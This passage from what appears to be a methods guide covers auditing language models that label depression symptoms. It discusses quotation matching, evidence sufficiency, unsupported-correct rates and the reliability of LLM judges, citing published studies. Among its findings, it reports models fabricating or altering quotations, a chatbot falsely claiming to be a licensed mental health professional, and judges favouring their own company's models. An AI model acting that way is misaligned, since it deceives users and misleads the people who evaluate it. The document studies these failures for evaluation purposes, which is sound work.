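| 10 | 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 40 | 400 | 7.4% to 13.3% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% |

If a model makes ten errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as low as one in 18 or higher than one in six. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. An audit of 100 cases is enough to show that a model has a serious problem, but too small to rank two models with error rates of 8% and 12%.

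The precision of an error rate depends on how many cases of the relevant kind the reference contains. Safe-Psych has 1,048 notes, but only about 94 of them (9%) count as insufficient, and every estimate of wrongful diagnosis on such notes depends on those 94. An error rate of 60% on 94 notes has an interval of roughly 50% to 69%. A random sample of 100 notes would contain only about nine insufficient ones. An auditor interested in abstention should therefore deliberately seek out insufficient texts, and keep them separate when estimating how often the model errs in ordinary use.

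Sentences from the same post are not independent cases. If a model misidentifies whom a post is about, it will probably mislabel several sentences in that post. The usual correction divides the number of sentences by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of sentences per post and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same post. With 500 sentences from 50 posts and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the audit provides about as much information as 179 independent sentences.

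## Checking quotations and criterion matches against the text

With a reference in place, an auditor can check a model's rationale for its label. The auditor splits the rationale into single claims, requires an evidence span for each, searches the text for that span, and judges whether the words meet the criterion. A program can do most of the searching, but auditors find many of the errors only in the last step.

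### Splitting the rationale

Suppose the chatbot had explained its answer to the invented post by writing, "For three weeks you have had insomnia, low energy, loss of interest and feelings of worthlessness." That sentence makes four claims, each of which could be true or false separately. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model for checking claims, gives a test for each one. A claim passes if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. It fails if it contradicts or misinterprets the document, or if the document gives no way to verify it.

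Splitting claims too finely creates new mistakes. In the post, "three weeks" applies only to the bad sleep. If an auditor checks "low energy" and "for three weeks" separately, both can pass, because the post mentions someone who can't get out of bed and a period of three weeks. Each claim should keep the person, the symptom and the period together, as in "the writer has had low energy for three weeks".

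Claims that a symptom is absent need evidence too. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared six interviews by clinicians with ten by a language model. Both the clinicians and the model recorded answers on topics that the interview had never raised, and all of these answers were negative. The model did this 2.5 times as often per session, and 95% of its unsupported answers were correct.

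The easiest way to get evidence spans is to ask for them in the prompt. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) describes a prompt that told the model to look for evidence from the past two weeks before it judged each symptom, and then to supply a supporting utterance. The prompt should also allow "no evidence" as an answer, because a model that must always quote something may quote words that have little to do with the symptom.

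### Searching for the quotation

The program first looks for an exact match, usually after removing punctuation and converting everything to lowercase. In *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, Saha and Edgcomb (2026) warn against changing more than the formatting when cleaning up a model's output. Their example is shortening "Simple Schizophrenia" to "schizophrenia", which changes the diagnosis.

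Exact matching catches invented quotations, but it also rejects harmless corrections. One post in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* contains the words "sometime i think i wa not meant for this world". Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed "sometime" to "sometimes" and "wa" to "was" when quoting them, so an exact search would flag the quotation as fabricated.

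Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences. A common version counts the characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, and divides by the length of the longer string:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

Claude's version differs by two letters out of 48 characters, so its similarity is 0.96, and a cutoff of 0.9 would accept it. The same cutoff would accept a serious misquotation. If a patient says, "I have not lost interest in my work or my friends", and a model leaves out "not", the quotation loses four of 49 characters and its similarity is 0.92. A program should therefore flag every fuzzy match in which the differences involve a negation, a pronoun, a verb's tense or a number. It should also pass on the patient's wording, not the model's, to whoever judges the criterion.

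Other methods compare the meaning of two passages by converting each into numbers, called embeddings. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) notes that different statements on the same subject can get high similarity scores. An invented "I feel hopeless" might then match a real "I feel tired", so embeddings are a poor tool for finding quotations.

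A quotation can also be exact and still misleading. "Feel worthless" appears word for word in "I don't feel worthless", so whoever judges the match should see the whole sentence and the ones around it. The suicide-risk detection system in *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) returns only phrases copied exactly from the input, which prevents made-up quotations, but a copied phrase can still be the wrong evidence.

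### Judging whether the words meet the criterion

A quotation can appear in the text without supporting the symptom, because it may describe someone else or an earlier time, or be part of a denial or a joke. A student who jokes "this exam makes me want to die, lol" has written an exact match for thoughts of death. Rules about whose symptoms and which period count, such as those in *EviDial*, help annotators treat these cases consistently. *EDA* also collects counter-evidence and qualifying context for each symptom, which is a good habit for auditors because a denial may come several paragraphs after the quotation.

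Auditors also have to decide how much inference to allow. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict factual checks treat legitimate medical inference as fabrication. Someone who writes "I go days without eating" has not mentioned appetite, yet many clinicians would infer a change in it. Auditors can record whether the text states the symptom, implies it or does neither, and report the error rate with and without the implied cases.

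Language models can do some of this judging, but their verdicts need checking. On the 12 claim-checking tasks in *FaithLens*, none of them psychiatric, GPT-4o averaged 76 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 averaged 83. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check 52 summaries of hospital stays by patients with a psychiatric diagnosis code. The model flagged 262 errors, but human reviewers upheld only 39, so its raw count would have overstated the errors almost sevenfold. It was much better at identifying which summaries contained any error at all (kappa 0.77), so a judge like this can help an auditor choose what to read first.

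### The invented post, step by step

Suppose the chatbot offers a quotation for each of its four claims about the writer.

| Claim | Quotation offered | Search result | Does the original text support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | "slept badly almost every night" | Exact match | Yes |
| Low energy | "can't get out of bed" | Exact match | No, this is the mother |
| Loss of interest | "I don't enjoy anything" | Fuzzy match, 0.91 | No, the post has "didn't" and refers to college |
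| Worthlessness | "I feel like a burden to everyone" | No match | No, the model invented the quotation |

An auditor who stopped after the exact search would accept two claims, and one who stopped after fuzzy matching would accept three. Only the insomnia claim passes the last step. The patient's own wording matters for the loss of interest because changing "didn't" to "don't" takes only two character edits but makes a symptom from college seem current.

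Researchers who work with text usually call PPV precision and sensitivity recall. The chatbot gave four matches and one was right, so its precision is 25%. The post supports only one symptom and the chatbot found it, so its recall is 100%. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.40$$

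Recall alone would make this answer look perfect.

### How GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored

*A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, by Prajval Bolegave and Pushpak Bhattacharya, scored three commercial models' explanations in a similar way. It used 1,017 social media posts of 20 to 180 words, selected for signs of distress or self-disclosure. Mental health professionals marked the words that showed depression and chose from 12 symptoms: the manual's nine plus social withdrawal, hopelessness and sensitivity to rejection. They found an average of 2.4 symptoms per post. Suicidal thoughts or self-harm appeared in 56.5% of posts and appetite changes in 3.4%.

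The zero-shot prompt asked whether a post showed signs of depression and, if so, for an explanation using phrases from the post and symptoms from the list. A few-shot version added symptom definitions and four posts with model explanations. Each explanation received three scores. Span recall was the share of the phrases marked by the professionals that the explanation included, by exact or fuzzy matching. Symptom F1 compared the symptoms in the explanation with the professionals' list. GPT-4.1 rated coherence from 1 to 5. The combined rating weighted span recall at 30%, symptom F1 at 40% and coherence at 30%.

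| Model and prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence (1–5) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.932 | 0.700 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, zero-shot | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.936 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.987 | 0.707 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, few-shot | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.952 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, few-shot | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.934 | 0.717 |

Gemini has no zero-shot score because its answers did not follow the required format. Of the other two models, GPT-4.1 included more of the marked phrases and Claude did slightly better on symptoms. The combined rating makes these modest scores look higher because coherence adds about 0.30 to every total, even for a fluent explanation with no correct phrases or symptoms. GPT-4.1 also rated its own answers.

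Neither of the other scores measures unsupported claims well. Span recall doesn't penalize extra or invented quotations, so an explanation that reprinted the entire post would score 1.0. F1 falls when a model names surplus symptoms, but it also falls when the model misses some. GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.546 could come from a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.86, which would mean it often names symptoms the post doesn't support, or from the reverse, which would mean it often misses symptoms. The paper doesn't report which is closer to the actual figures.

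Bolegave and Bhattacharya printed five explanations of one post, which allow a small check, but they did not count the types of error. The post's writer can "barely function at all", goes without eating and feels "not meant for this world". The professionals chose five symptoms: appetite change, worthlessness, trouble concentrating, suicidal thoughts and hopelessness.

| Explanation | Correct, out of 5 | Surplus symptoms from the list | Missed |
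|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 4 | Fatigue, loss of interest | Concentration |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, zero-shot | 4 | Fatigue | Concentration |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 4 | Loss of interest | Concentration |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, few-shot | 5 | Fatigue, depressed mood | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, few-shot | 5 | Fatigue, slowing, depressed mood | None |

All five explanations cited the line about barely functioning as evidence of fatigue or lost interest. None contained an invented quotation, although three cleaned up the writer's typing. For depressed mood, Claude cited only the post's "overall tone", which a check requiring a quotation would have caught. The other surplus symptoms came from reading too much into words that were in the post. Some of these symptoms are debatable, since another clinician might well accept fatigue in someone who can barely function. The dataset can't settle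 such cases because its sample record lists phrases and symptoms without linking them.

The symptom score also relies on a keyword search, which doesn't distinguish symptoms an explanation asserts from those it rules out. For example, a careful answer to the invented post might read, "You describe poor sleep. Nothing here suggests fatigue, worthlessness or suicidal thoughts." A keyword search finds four symptoms in this answer, of which the reference confirms one. The F1 is 0.40, the same as for the chatbot's unsupported answer, even though the careful answer contains no mistake. Conversely, an explanation that denied all five of the professionals' symptoms in the post above would get a perfect score.

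Denials probably had little effect on the published scores, because the prompt asked for symptoms that were present and none of the five printed explanations rules one out. Passing mentions may matter more. For example, GPT-4.1's few-shot explanation does not list fatigue, but it ends by describing a loss of "function and energy", which a keyword for low energy could match. Keyword scoring could seriously distort the scores in an audit with many healthy writers, where good answers would often rule symptoms out. Scoring the claims from the first step avoids this problem.

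### Published rates of fabricated and unsupported evidence

*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test of evidence-finding. The test could not measure fabrication because the organisers left out people whom experts had rated as having no suicide risk, so there was always evidence to find. Fifteen teams submitted results from systems built around open models. The organisers gave them 162 Reddit posts by 125 people, along with each person's suicide risk level, and asked for the phrases that supported that level. Two graduate students in clinical psychology had marked the reference phrases.

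The best team reached a recall of 0.944, but the scoring used embeddings, which give credit for similar meaning even when the wording differs. Precision ranged only from 0.888 to 0.917 across all the teams, too narrow a range to separate reliable systems from unreliable ones. One team's recall dropped from 0.939 to 0.390 when the organisers penalised it for highlighting more text than the annotators had. Chim and colleagues mention that models invented phrases and corrected typos in their quotations. Most teams realigned their quotations with the posts before submitting them, so the submissions don't show how often this happened. An auditor should therefore score a model's raw output before repairing it.

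Two studies outside psychiatry counted quotations that did not match the source text. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark for finding the words that express an emotion, reports that 12% to 16% of the spans from three small models did not appear in the text under its basic prompt. That figure includes quotations with corrected typos, because the matching ignored only punctuation and capitalization. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) classified the quotations in Microsoft Copilot's analyses of qualitative research data as verbatim, modified or fabricated. More than half were not verbatim.

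*R-GCRED* (2026), a depression-screening system, gives 7.6% as the share of evidence items that assert a symptom without support in the source, and 1.9% after a verification step. However, these figures come from a table headed "Expected robustness analysis", so they may be projections.

Studies of psychiatric records and interviews have mostly counted unsupported matches rather than invented quotations. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models whether each of 358 notes from a Colombian hospital mentioned particular psychiatric concepts. Across 109 concepts, average zero-shot precision ranged from 0.13 for Aya-8B to 0.57 for Mistral-small. The models only had to detect an explicit mention, not decide whether the patient currently had the symptom. Rare concepts lower these averages, and the models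 date from 2025 or earlier. The models answered yes or no without quoting the notes, so the study did not test whether they would invent quotations.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, looked more closely at why matches fail. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate 39 items zero-shot from interviews with 101 cancer patients. The prompt included the passage where each item came up, told the models to require clear evidence, and asked for a brief rationale. Psychiatrists did not confirm 18% to 27% of the items the models rated clinically significant. A psychiatrist then reviewed every one of these disagreements and set aside those where the interview was ambiguous.

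The most common cause of ratings that were definitely too high was misapplying the criteria for frequency, duration or impact, which explained 48% of them for GPT-4o, 52% for Claude and 57% for Gemini. Another 21% to 29% came from using evidence about the wrong symptom, the wrong period or a physical illness. In any of these cases the patient could have said the words, and a quotation search would then have found them. The review had no category for invented quotations, so it gives no rate for them.

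Kim and colleagues also had three newer models score how specifically each rationale cited evidence. For GPT-4o and Claude, more specific citations were associated with larger rating errors, while Gemini showed no such link. This doesn't show that quoting causes errors, since models may cite more in difficult cases, but an auditor shouldn't treat a large number of quotations as a reason to trust a rationale.

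| Study | What counted as an error | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SEER* | Quotation not in the text | Quotations | 12–16%, three small models |
| *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* | Quotation modified or fabricated | Quotations | Over 50%, Copilot |
| Zhang and colleagues | Event that reviewers had to correct | Events extracted | 4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
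| Frydman-Gani and colleagues | "Yes" for a concept not in the reference | "Yes" answers, averaged over concepts | 43–87%, 11 open models |
| Kim and colleagues | Significant rating that psychiatrists did not share | Significant ratings | 18–27%, three models |

These rates can't be ranked against one another. Zhang and colleagues' 4% is 629 errors among 15,891 events, but those events came from only 52 hospital records, an average of about 12 errors per record. Some of those errors are about dates, not symptoms. The rate for the invented post also depends on what is counted. The chatbot fabricated one of its four quotations, so the rate is 25% per quotation but 100% per post, since there is only one post.

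If a model fabricates 4% of its claims independently and makes six claims per post, the share of posts with at least one fabrication is

$$1 - 0.96^6 = 0.22$$

Errors often cluster in the same posts, which would lower that share. Readers can calculate the rate they need if the counts of claims, posts and patients are published along with the errors.

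## Judging whether the text holds enough evidence

An auditor can check quotations only if the model provides them, and many prompts ask for just a yes or no on each symptom. The auditor then has to judge whether someone who read only the interview could have answered the question.

Often nobody could judge a symptom from the interview because it never came up, yet the model may still match the questionnaire score. Suppose 70% of participants report no sleep problem. A model that always answers "no sleep problem", whatever the interview contains, is right 70% of the time on that symptom. In a clinic where most patients sleep badly, it would be wrong about most of them, and the original 70% score would not have revealed this weakness.

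Xu and colleagues built EviDial to separate answers that the interview supports from answers that only match the label. They also tested whether language models can make that distinction, and the results were discouraging.

### Cells, states and rules

EviDial divides its interviews into cells, each pairing one participant with one symptom. Most of the material comes from two collections. PDCH contains interviews with 72 patients at a Chinese psychiatric hospital, scored on the HAMD-17. E-DAIC contains English-language interviews about distress with 271 people, who filled in the PHQ-8. Xu and colleagues matched the two scales to a common list of nine symptoms, leaving out concentration for PDCH and suicidal thoughts for E-DAIC. This leaves eight symptoms for each of 343 people, or 2,744 cells. A cell's label is "yes" if the person scored above zero on that item, so even a mild symptom counts.

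Each cell has one of four evidence states, depending on which answers the interview leaves open. The table's statements about sleep are invented.

| State | Meaning | Example for a sleep cell |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No usable evidence | Sleep never comes up |
| Partial | Some evidence, but both "yes" and "no" remain possible | "I fall asleep easily" |
| Conflicting | The evidence contradicts itself | "I barely slept this week", and later "I slept fine all week" |
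| Sufficient | The evidence allows only one answer | "I've been awake half the night all week" |

Before assigning a state, an annotator has to discard statements that do not count. EviDial has four rules for this, called binding operations.

- **Subject.** The statement must be about the participant. "My mother can't sleep at all" is no evidence about the speaker.
- **Time.** It must fall within the period that the rating scale covers, which excludes "I had terrible insomnia in college".
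- **Scope.** It must cover enough of the symptom to settle the answer. One component is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires evidence on all of them. Someone who falls asleep easily may still wake at four every morning.
- **Withdrawal.** It must survive the rest of the interview, which rules out a complaint about this week that the speaker later corrects to last month.

"Absent" therefore covers more than symptoms the post never mentions. In the invented post about the house move, appetite would be absent because it never comes up, but fatigue would also be absent, even though the post mentions someone who can't get out of bed. Poor sleep would count as "sufficient".

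### How much evidence the interviews contain

The true evidence state of each cell is unknown, so Xu and colleagues built a reference from the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a statistical model that estimates the most likely state from their votes. By this reference, 82.8% of the cells lacked sufficient evidence for the label that a model is supposed to predict, with 42.6% having no usable evidence and 40.2% having partial evidence. Another 17.1% had sufficient evidence, and none had conflicting evidence.

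That average combines two very different rates. Evidence was sufficient in 74.1% of the PDCH cells and 1.9% of the E-DAIC cells. One likely reason is the kind of interview. A psychiatrist making a diagnosis has to ask about the symptoms, and the PDCH interviews have a median of 276 speaker turns. *Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models* describes the E-DAIC interviews as semi-clinical conversations led by Ellie, a virtual interviewer, and in EviDial they have a median of 60 turns. Differences in language and rating scale could also have contributed, as could the reformatting of the E-DAIC transcripts, which Xu and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet without checking independently that the clinical meaning survived.

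Claude judged fewer than half of the PDCH cells and Gemini judged none, so more than half rest on Qwen's judgment alone. This makes the 74.1% figure less reliable than it looks.

E-DAIC supplies 79% of all the cells, which pulls the overall figure toward its own. If the two collections had equal weight, 62% of cells would lack sufficient evidence instead of 82.8%. An auditor shouldn't apply either number to other interviews, where the share may be close to zero or close to 100%. It makes more sense to measure the share in the material being audited.

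### Counting correct answers without support

The unsupported-correct rate is the share of all planned predictions that match the label without sufficient evidence for the answer:

$$\text{UCR} = \frac{U + D}{N - R}$$

$U$ counts correct answers for which the evidence is absent, partial or conflicting. $D$ counts correct answers for which the interview contains sufficient evidence of the opposite. $N$ is the number of planned predictions, and $R$ removes answers on cells whose evidence state the reference left unresolved. Dividing $U + D$ by the number of correct answers instead gives the share of correct answers that lack support. Xu and colleagues call this share "hit caliber", although higher values are worse.

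They tested three small commercial models on 87 cells from 76 participants. GPT-5-mini matched the label in 52 of them when the prompt simply asked whether the symptom was present. In 42 of those 52, the interview did not contain sufficient evidence for the answer. There were no unresolved cells, so

$$\text{UCR} = \frac{42}{87} = 0.483, \qquad \text{hit caliber} = \frac{42}{52} = 0.808$$

An accuracy table would credit the model with 52 successes, of which the interviews support ten.

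Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus also got 52 right with this prompt, though not the same 52. All three models were right on 42 cells (coincidentally the same number as above). The interviews supported the answer in eight of these, and the evidence was absent or partial in 28. In the other six, the interviews held enough evidence for the opposite answer. For example, a participant might describe a symptom in the interview but score zero for it on the questionnaire. Because answers are scored against the questionnaire, a model that answered from the interview would be marked wrong on these six.

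Three other prompts were meant to tie the answers to the evidence. The first required the model to find a decisive quotation from the participant and check whose symptom it was, when it occurred and what it covered. The second also required the model to check whether the interview held enough evidence, and to abstain if it did not. The third, a structured version, had the model list the evidence, name its state and abstain unless the evidence was sufficient. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for GPT-5-mini.

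| Prompt | Answered, of 87 | Correct | Supported | Unsupported | UCR | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 83 | 52 | 10 | 42 | 0.483 | 0.808 |
| Quotation required | 71 | 52 | 11 | 41 | 0.471 | 0.788 |
| Sufficiency check | 59 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 0.402 | 0.778 |
| Structured evidence | 46 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 0.368 | 0.889 |

Requiring a quotation hardly changed the number of unsupported successes, but it reduced GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 31 to 19, a benefit the UCR doesn't measure. With the sufficiency check, the UCR fell because the model answered less often, while the number of supported answers stayed at ten. The structured prompt had the lowest UCR of the four but also the fewest supported answers. Anyone who reports a UCR should therefore also report the number of answered cells and the number of supported answers, because a model can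 lower its UCR just by answering less often.

Across all three models and four prompts, 69.2% to 96.9% of correct answers lacked sufficient evidence. Gemini had both the lowest and the highest rate. With the sufficiency check, it answered only 30 cells and got 26 right, 18 of them without sufficient evidence. With the structured prompt, which included an instruction to abstain unless the evidence was sufficient, it answered 86 of the 87 cells and got 32 right, but the interviews supported only one of those correct answers.

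### Testing the result

EviDial's biggest weakness is how it handles "no". The reference contains no cell with sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent, so every correct "no" counts as unsupported, even after a plain denial. This is partly due to the scope rule, which requires a denial to cover every component of the symptom, but more to the judges. When Xu and colleagues inserted denials that should have been sufficient, Gemini recognised 10 of the 16 on which it returned a valid judgment, and Claude recognised none of 5. The method of combining votes also mattered. A simple plurality of the same votes gave six cells with sufficient evidence of absence, while the statistical model gave none.

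Xu and colleagues reply that positive labels often lack sufficient evidence too. Evidence for one component would have been enough for a positive label, yet 76.0% of cells with a positive label lacked sufficient evidence, compared with 91.7% of those with a negative label. This answers the worry about denials well, but it is weaker evidence about interviews in general, because most of the positive cells without sufficient evidence come from one dataset. PDCH has only about 150 cells without sufficient evidence across both labels, so at least 1,000 of the roughly 1,160 such positive cells must come from E-DAIC.

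A check against human judgment supports the result more directly. Two people labeled 120 cells without seeing the reference, and a third settled their disagreements. Their consensus matched the reference on 76.5% of the cells. Xu and colleagues then rescored the part of the model audit that overlapped with those cells. The share of correct answers that lacked support averaged 79.1% with the human labels and 81.8% with the automated ones, and the two differed by at most 4.9 percentage points for any combination of model and prompt. The overlap covers only part of a small audit, but this agreement makes it unlikely that the judges' errors alone produced the result.

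The audit is too small to rank models. It ran each combination only once, and the 95% interval for GPT-5-mini's UCR of 0.483 runs from 0.38 to 0.59. All three tested models were lighter and cheaper than their makers' best, and two of the model families tested, Gemini and Qwen, also supplied judges. Xu and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and leave frontier models to later work.

This figure also doesn't show how the models reason. About 83% of the 2,744 cells lack sufficient evidence, so if a model's correct answers were scattered at random over all the cells, about the same share of them would too. GPT-5-mini's 81% is almost the same. The number mostly reflects the interviews, and could come from a model that reads carefully and guesses when it has to or from one that ignores the text. A stronger model would face the same shortage of evidence, and could give fewer unsupported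 answers only by declining to answer.

The audit shows that, on interviews like those in E-DAIC, high accuracy for individual symptoms is not evidence that a model based its answers on what participants said.

### Whether language models can do the checking

EviDial involved people for only a sample of its cells. Judging all 2,744 by hand, with two annotators each, would take nearly 5,500 judgments, which makes it tempting to use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies another model's output.

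Xu and colleagues tested their judges by altering the interviews so that the correct evidence state was known in advance. Some changes deleted the evidence, had the speaker take it back, or added a contradiction. Others inserted a distracting remark but left the evidence in place, which should not have changed the state. People identified the intended state in 80% to 92% of cases, depending on the kind of change, while single LLM judges did so in 4% to 28%.

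The judges had trouble with problems like those in the invented post. When the text included an added remark about another person, Claude gave the right state in 2 of 11 cases, and Gemini and Qwen gave it in none. When speakers contradicted themselves, Gemini usually treated the denial as decisive (10 of 12 valid judgments), and Claude recognised the conflict in 1 of 13. Some failures in the first run were technical, such as provider errors and answers in the wrong format, but accuracy after repairs was still far below Xu and colleagues' passing mark of 85%.

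Although the judges were this poor, the reference they produced agreed with people on three-quarters of the sample. This is probably because most ordinary cells are easy, since the interview barely touches on the symptom. The altered interviews contain a higher share of hard cases, which are also where unsupported matches arise.

### Why more judges add little

An obvious remedy is to ask several models and take a vote. This works if the judges make different mistakes. An earlier panel in the EviDial project had five judge protocols rate 5,283 cells, and their agreement looked excellent, with a kappa of 0.785 and a unanimous verdict on 73.1% of the cells. Xu and colleagues then calculated how much separate information the five sets of votes contained. From the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the table of correlations between judges, they computed

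$$\frac{\left(\sum \lambda\right)^2}{\sum \lambda^2} = 1.40$$

The five judges' votes provided about as much information as those of 1.4 independent raters. This measure would be 5 if their votes were uncorrelated and 1 if they always voted alike.

This figure needs careful interpretation, as Xu and colleagues point out in an appendix. Accurate judges also agree with each other, because they are usually right. If five raters each make mistakes 5% of the time, independently, on a question where "yes" and "no" are equally common, their votes correlate at 0.81 and the same formula gives 1.38. A low figure can therefore come from shared errors or from shared accuracy, and the votes alone can't show which.

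Separating the two takes correct answers to compare with. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task isn't psychiatric, but it resembles deciding whether a statement supports a criterion. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, so Kohli could measure the correlation between the judges' errors, which averaged 0.391. The effective number of independent judges is then

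$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including methods that had access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from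 independent judges.

A medical study found a similar limit, with all four of its judges more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), the judges assessed whether chatbot replies dealt appropriately with a question when half of the last message was missing. The judges approved between 66% and 84% of 50 replies, while the clinicians approved 52% and 70%. When all four judges approved a reply, the stricter clinician agreed in 74% of cases. The clinicians often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.47), so there is no single correct approval rate. Requiring a unanimous verdict matched the stricter clinician better than accepting a tie did, but with only 50 replies the difference may be due to chance.

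Afrasyab also found a reason not to let a model grade itself. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the three judges from other companies put the figure at 30%. Part of that difference arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards all models. After adjustment for leniency, judges still tended to favor models from their own company, though the effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, adds that a judge may be unable to recognise errors made by other models in its family.

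### Fabrications in mental health chatbot replies

Judges are no more reliable when the error is a fabrication. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, collected 4,418 chatbot replies to mental health questions. Three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and caregivers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disputes. Only 87 replies, about 2%, contained a fabrication.

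The judge models rated each reply for fabrication on a scale from 1 to 10, and the team chose the cutoff that gave the best F1. GPT-4o-mini found 9.3% of the fabrications, GPT-5 15.4% and o3 7.6%. In one case, a chatbot explained a treatment for depression accurately but falsely introduced itself as "a licensed mental health professional". The judge scored the reply 2 out of 10 for fabrication and called it mostly accurate.

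GPT-5's accuracy was nevertheless 93.6%. A judge that passed every reply without reading it would have been 98% accurate on the full collection, because fabrications are so rare there. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was only 54.6%, but it was tested on about as many fabricated replies as sound ones, so the two accuracies aren't comparable. In an audit for rare errors, the share of errors found and the share of flags that are correct are far more informative than accuracy.

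Hussain and colleagues did better by having a language model score narrower features, such as whether a named person or drug seemed real and how much the reply hedged, and training conventional classifiers on those scores. The best version they highlight reached an F1 of 0.717, with a precision of 0.767 and a recall of 0.673, also on balanced samples. At the 2% fabrication rate in the full collection, the same classifier would catch about 59 of the 87 fabrications and wrongly flag nearly 900 sound replies. It could still help decide which replies a person reads first, but it couldn't produce an error rate by itself.

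People found the task hard too. Among 55 annotators who met a minimum standard, the average F1 was 0.536, and licensed mental health providers scored lower (0.426) than members of the public (0.667). Some of the judges' apparent misses may therefore be debatable. The task also differs from checking a psychiatric label, because the judge had no source text and had to rely on its own knowledge. An auditor who has the patient's words should use a simple text search, rather than a judge, to find invented quotations.

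### When to use a judge, and how to validate it

Judges have done well on narrower questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) used seven yes-or-no questions, written with clinicians, about replies to users with psychosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa with the human consensus was 0.75, close to the 0.80 between the two human raters, and a majority vote of three judges reached 0.74. Agreement varied widely between questions. Gemini agreed perfectly with people on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but the three-judge vote had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished a delusion. The human raters had no clinical training and there were only 64 replies, so these figures are better evidence that judges can apply clear criteria as lay readers do than that they match a psychiatrist.

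*VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, compared its judges with practising clinicians. After the team narrowed the questions and put them in a fixed order, agreement between the judges and the clinicians was at least 0.77, about the same as agreement among the clinicians. Presacan and colleagues gave their Safe-Psych judge a similarly narrow task, sorting replies into diagnoses, requests for information and abstentions, and checked it on 149 replies labeled by three people.

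An auditor can reasonably give a judge questions of this kind, such as "Does the answer name a disorder?" or "Is this sentence about the writer or someone else?", provided the judge passes a test on each question. For now, people should decide whether an interview as a whole contains enough evidence, given how the EviDial judges handled the altered interviews. If people are short of time, a judge can sort the cases, and people can read everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

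Testing a judge requires human labels, because statistics computed without them don't measure its accuracy. In Lin's experiment, which covered 880 combinations of model, wording and scoring method, the consistency of the symptom scores had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.02). Agreement across rewordings of the instructions had a much higher correlation with accuracy (0.71). Checking this agreement can reveal a judge whose answers depend on the wording, but a judge that gives the same answer to every wording may still be wrong.

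Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why internal consistency is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims. A standard consistency coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. Zhu knew the correct verdicts from how the answers were built and could compare the judge's verdicts with them. The judge almost never rejected a claim that was present, but it accepted 10.4% of those that were absent, often where the answer contained a different statement on the same topic. Wrongly accepting absent claims is especially harmful in an audit of unsupported matches, because it makes the audited model look better.

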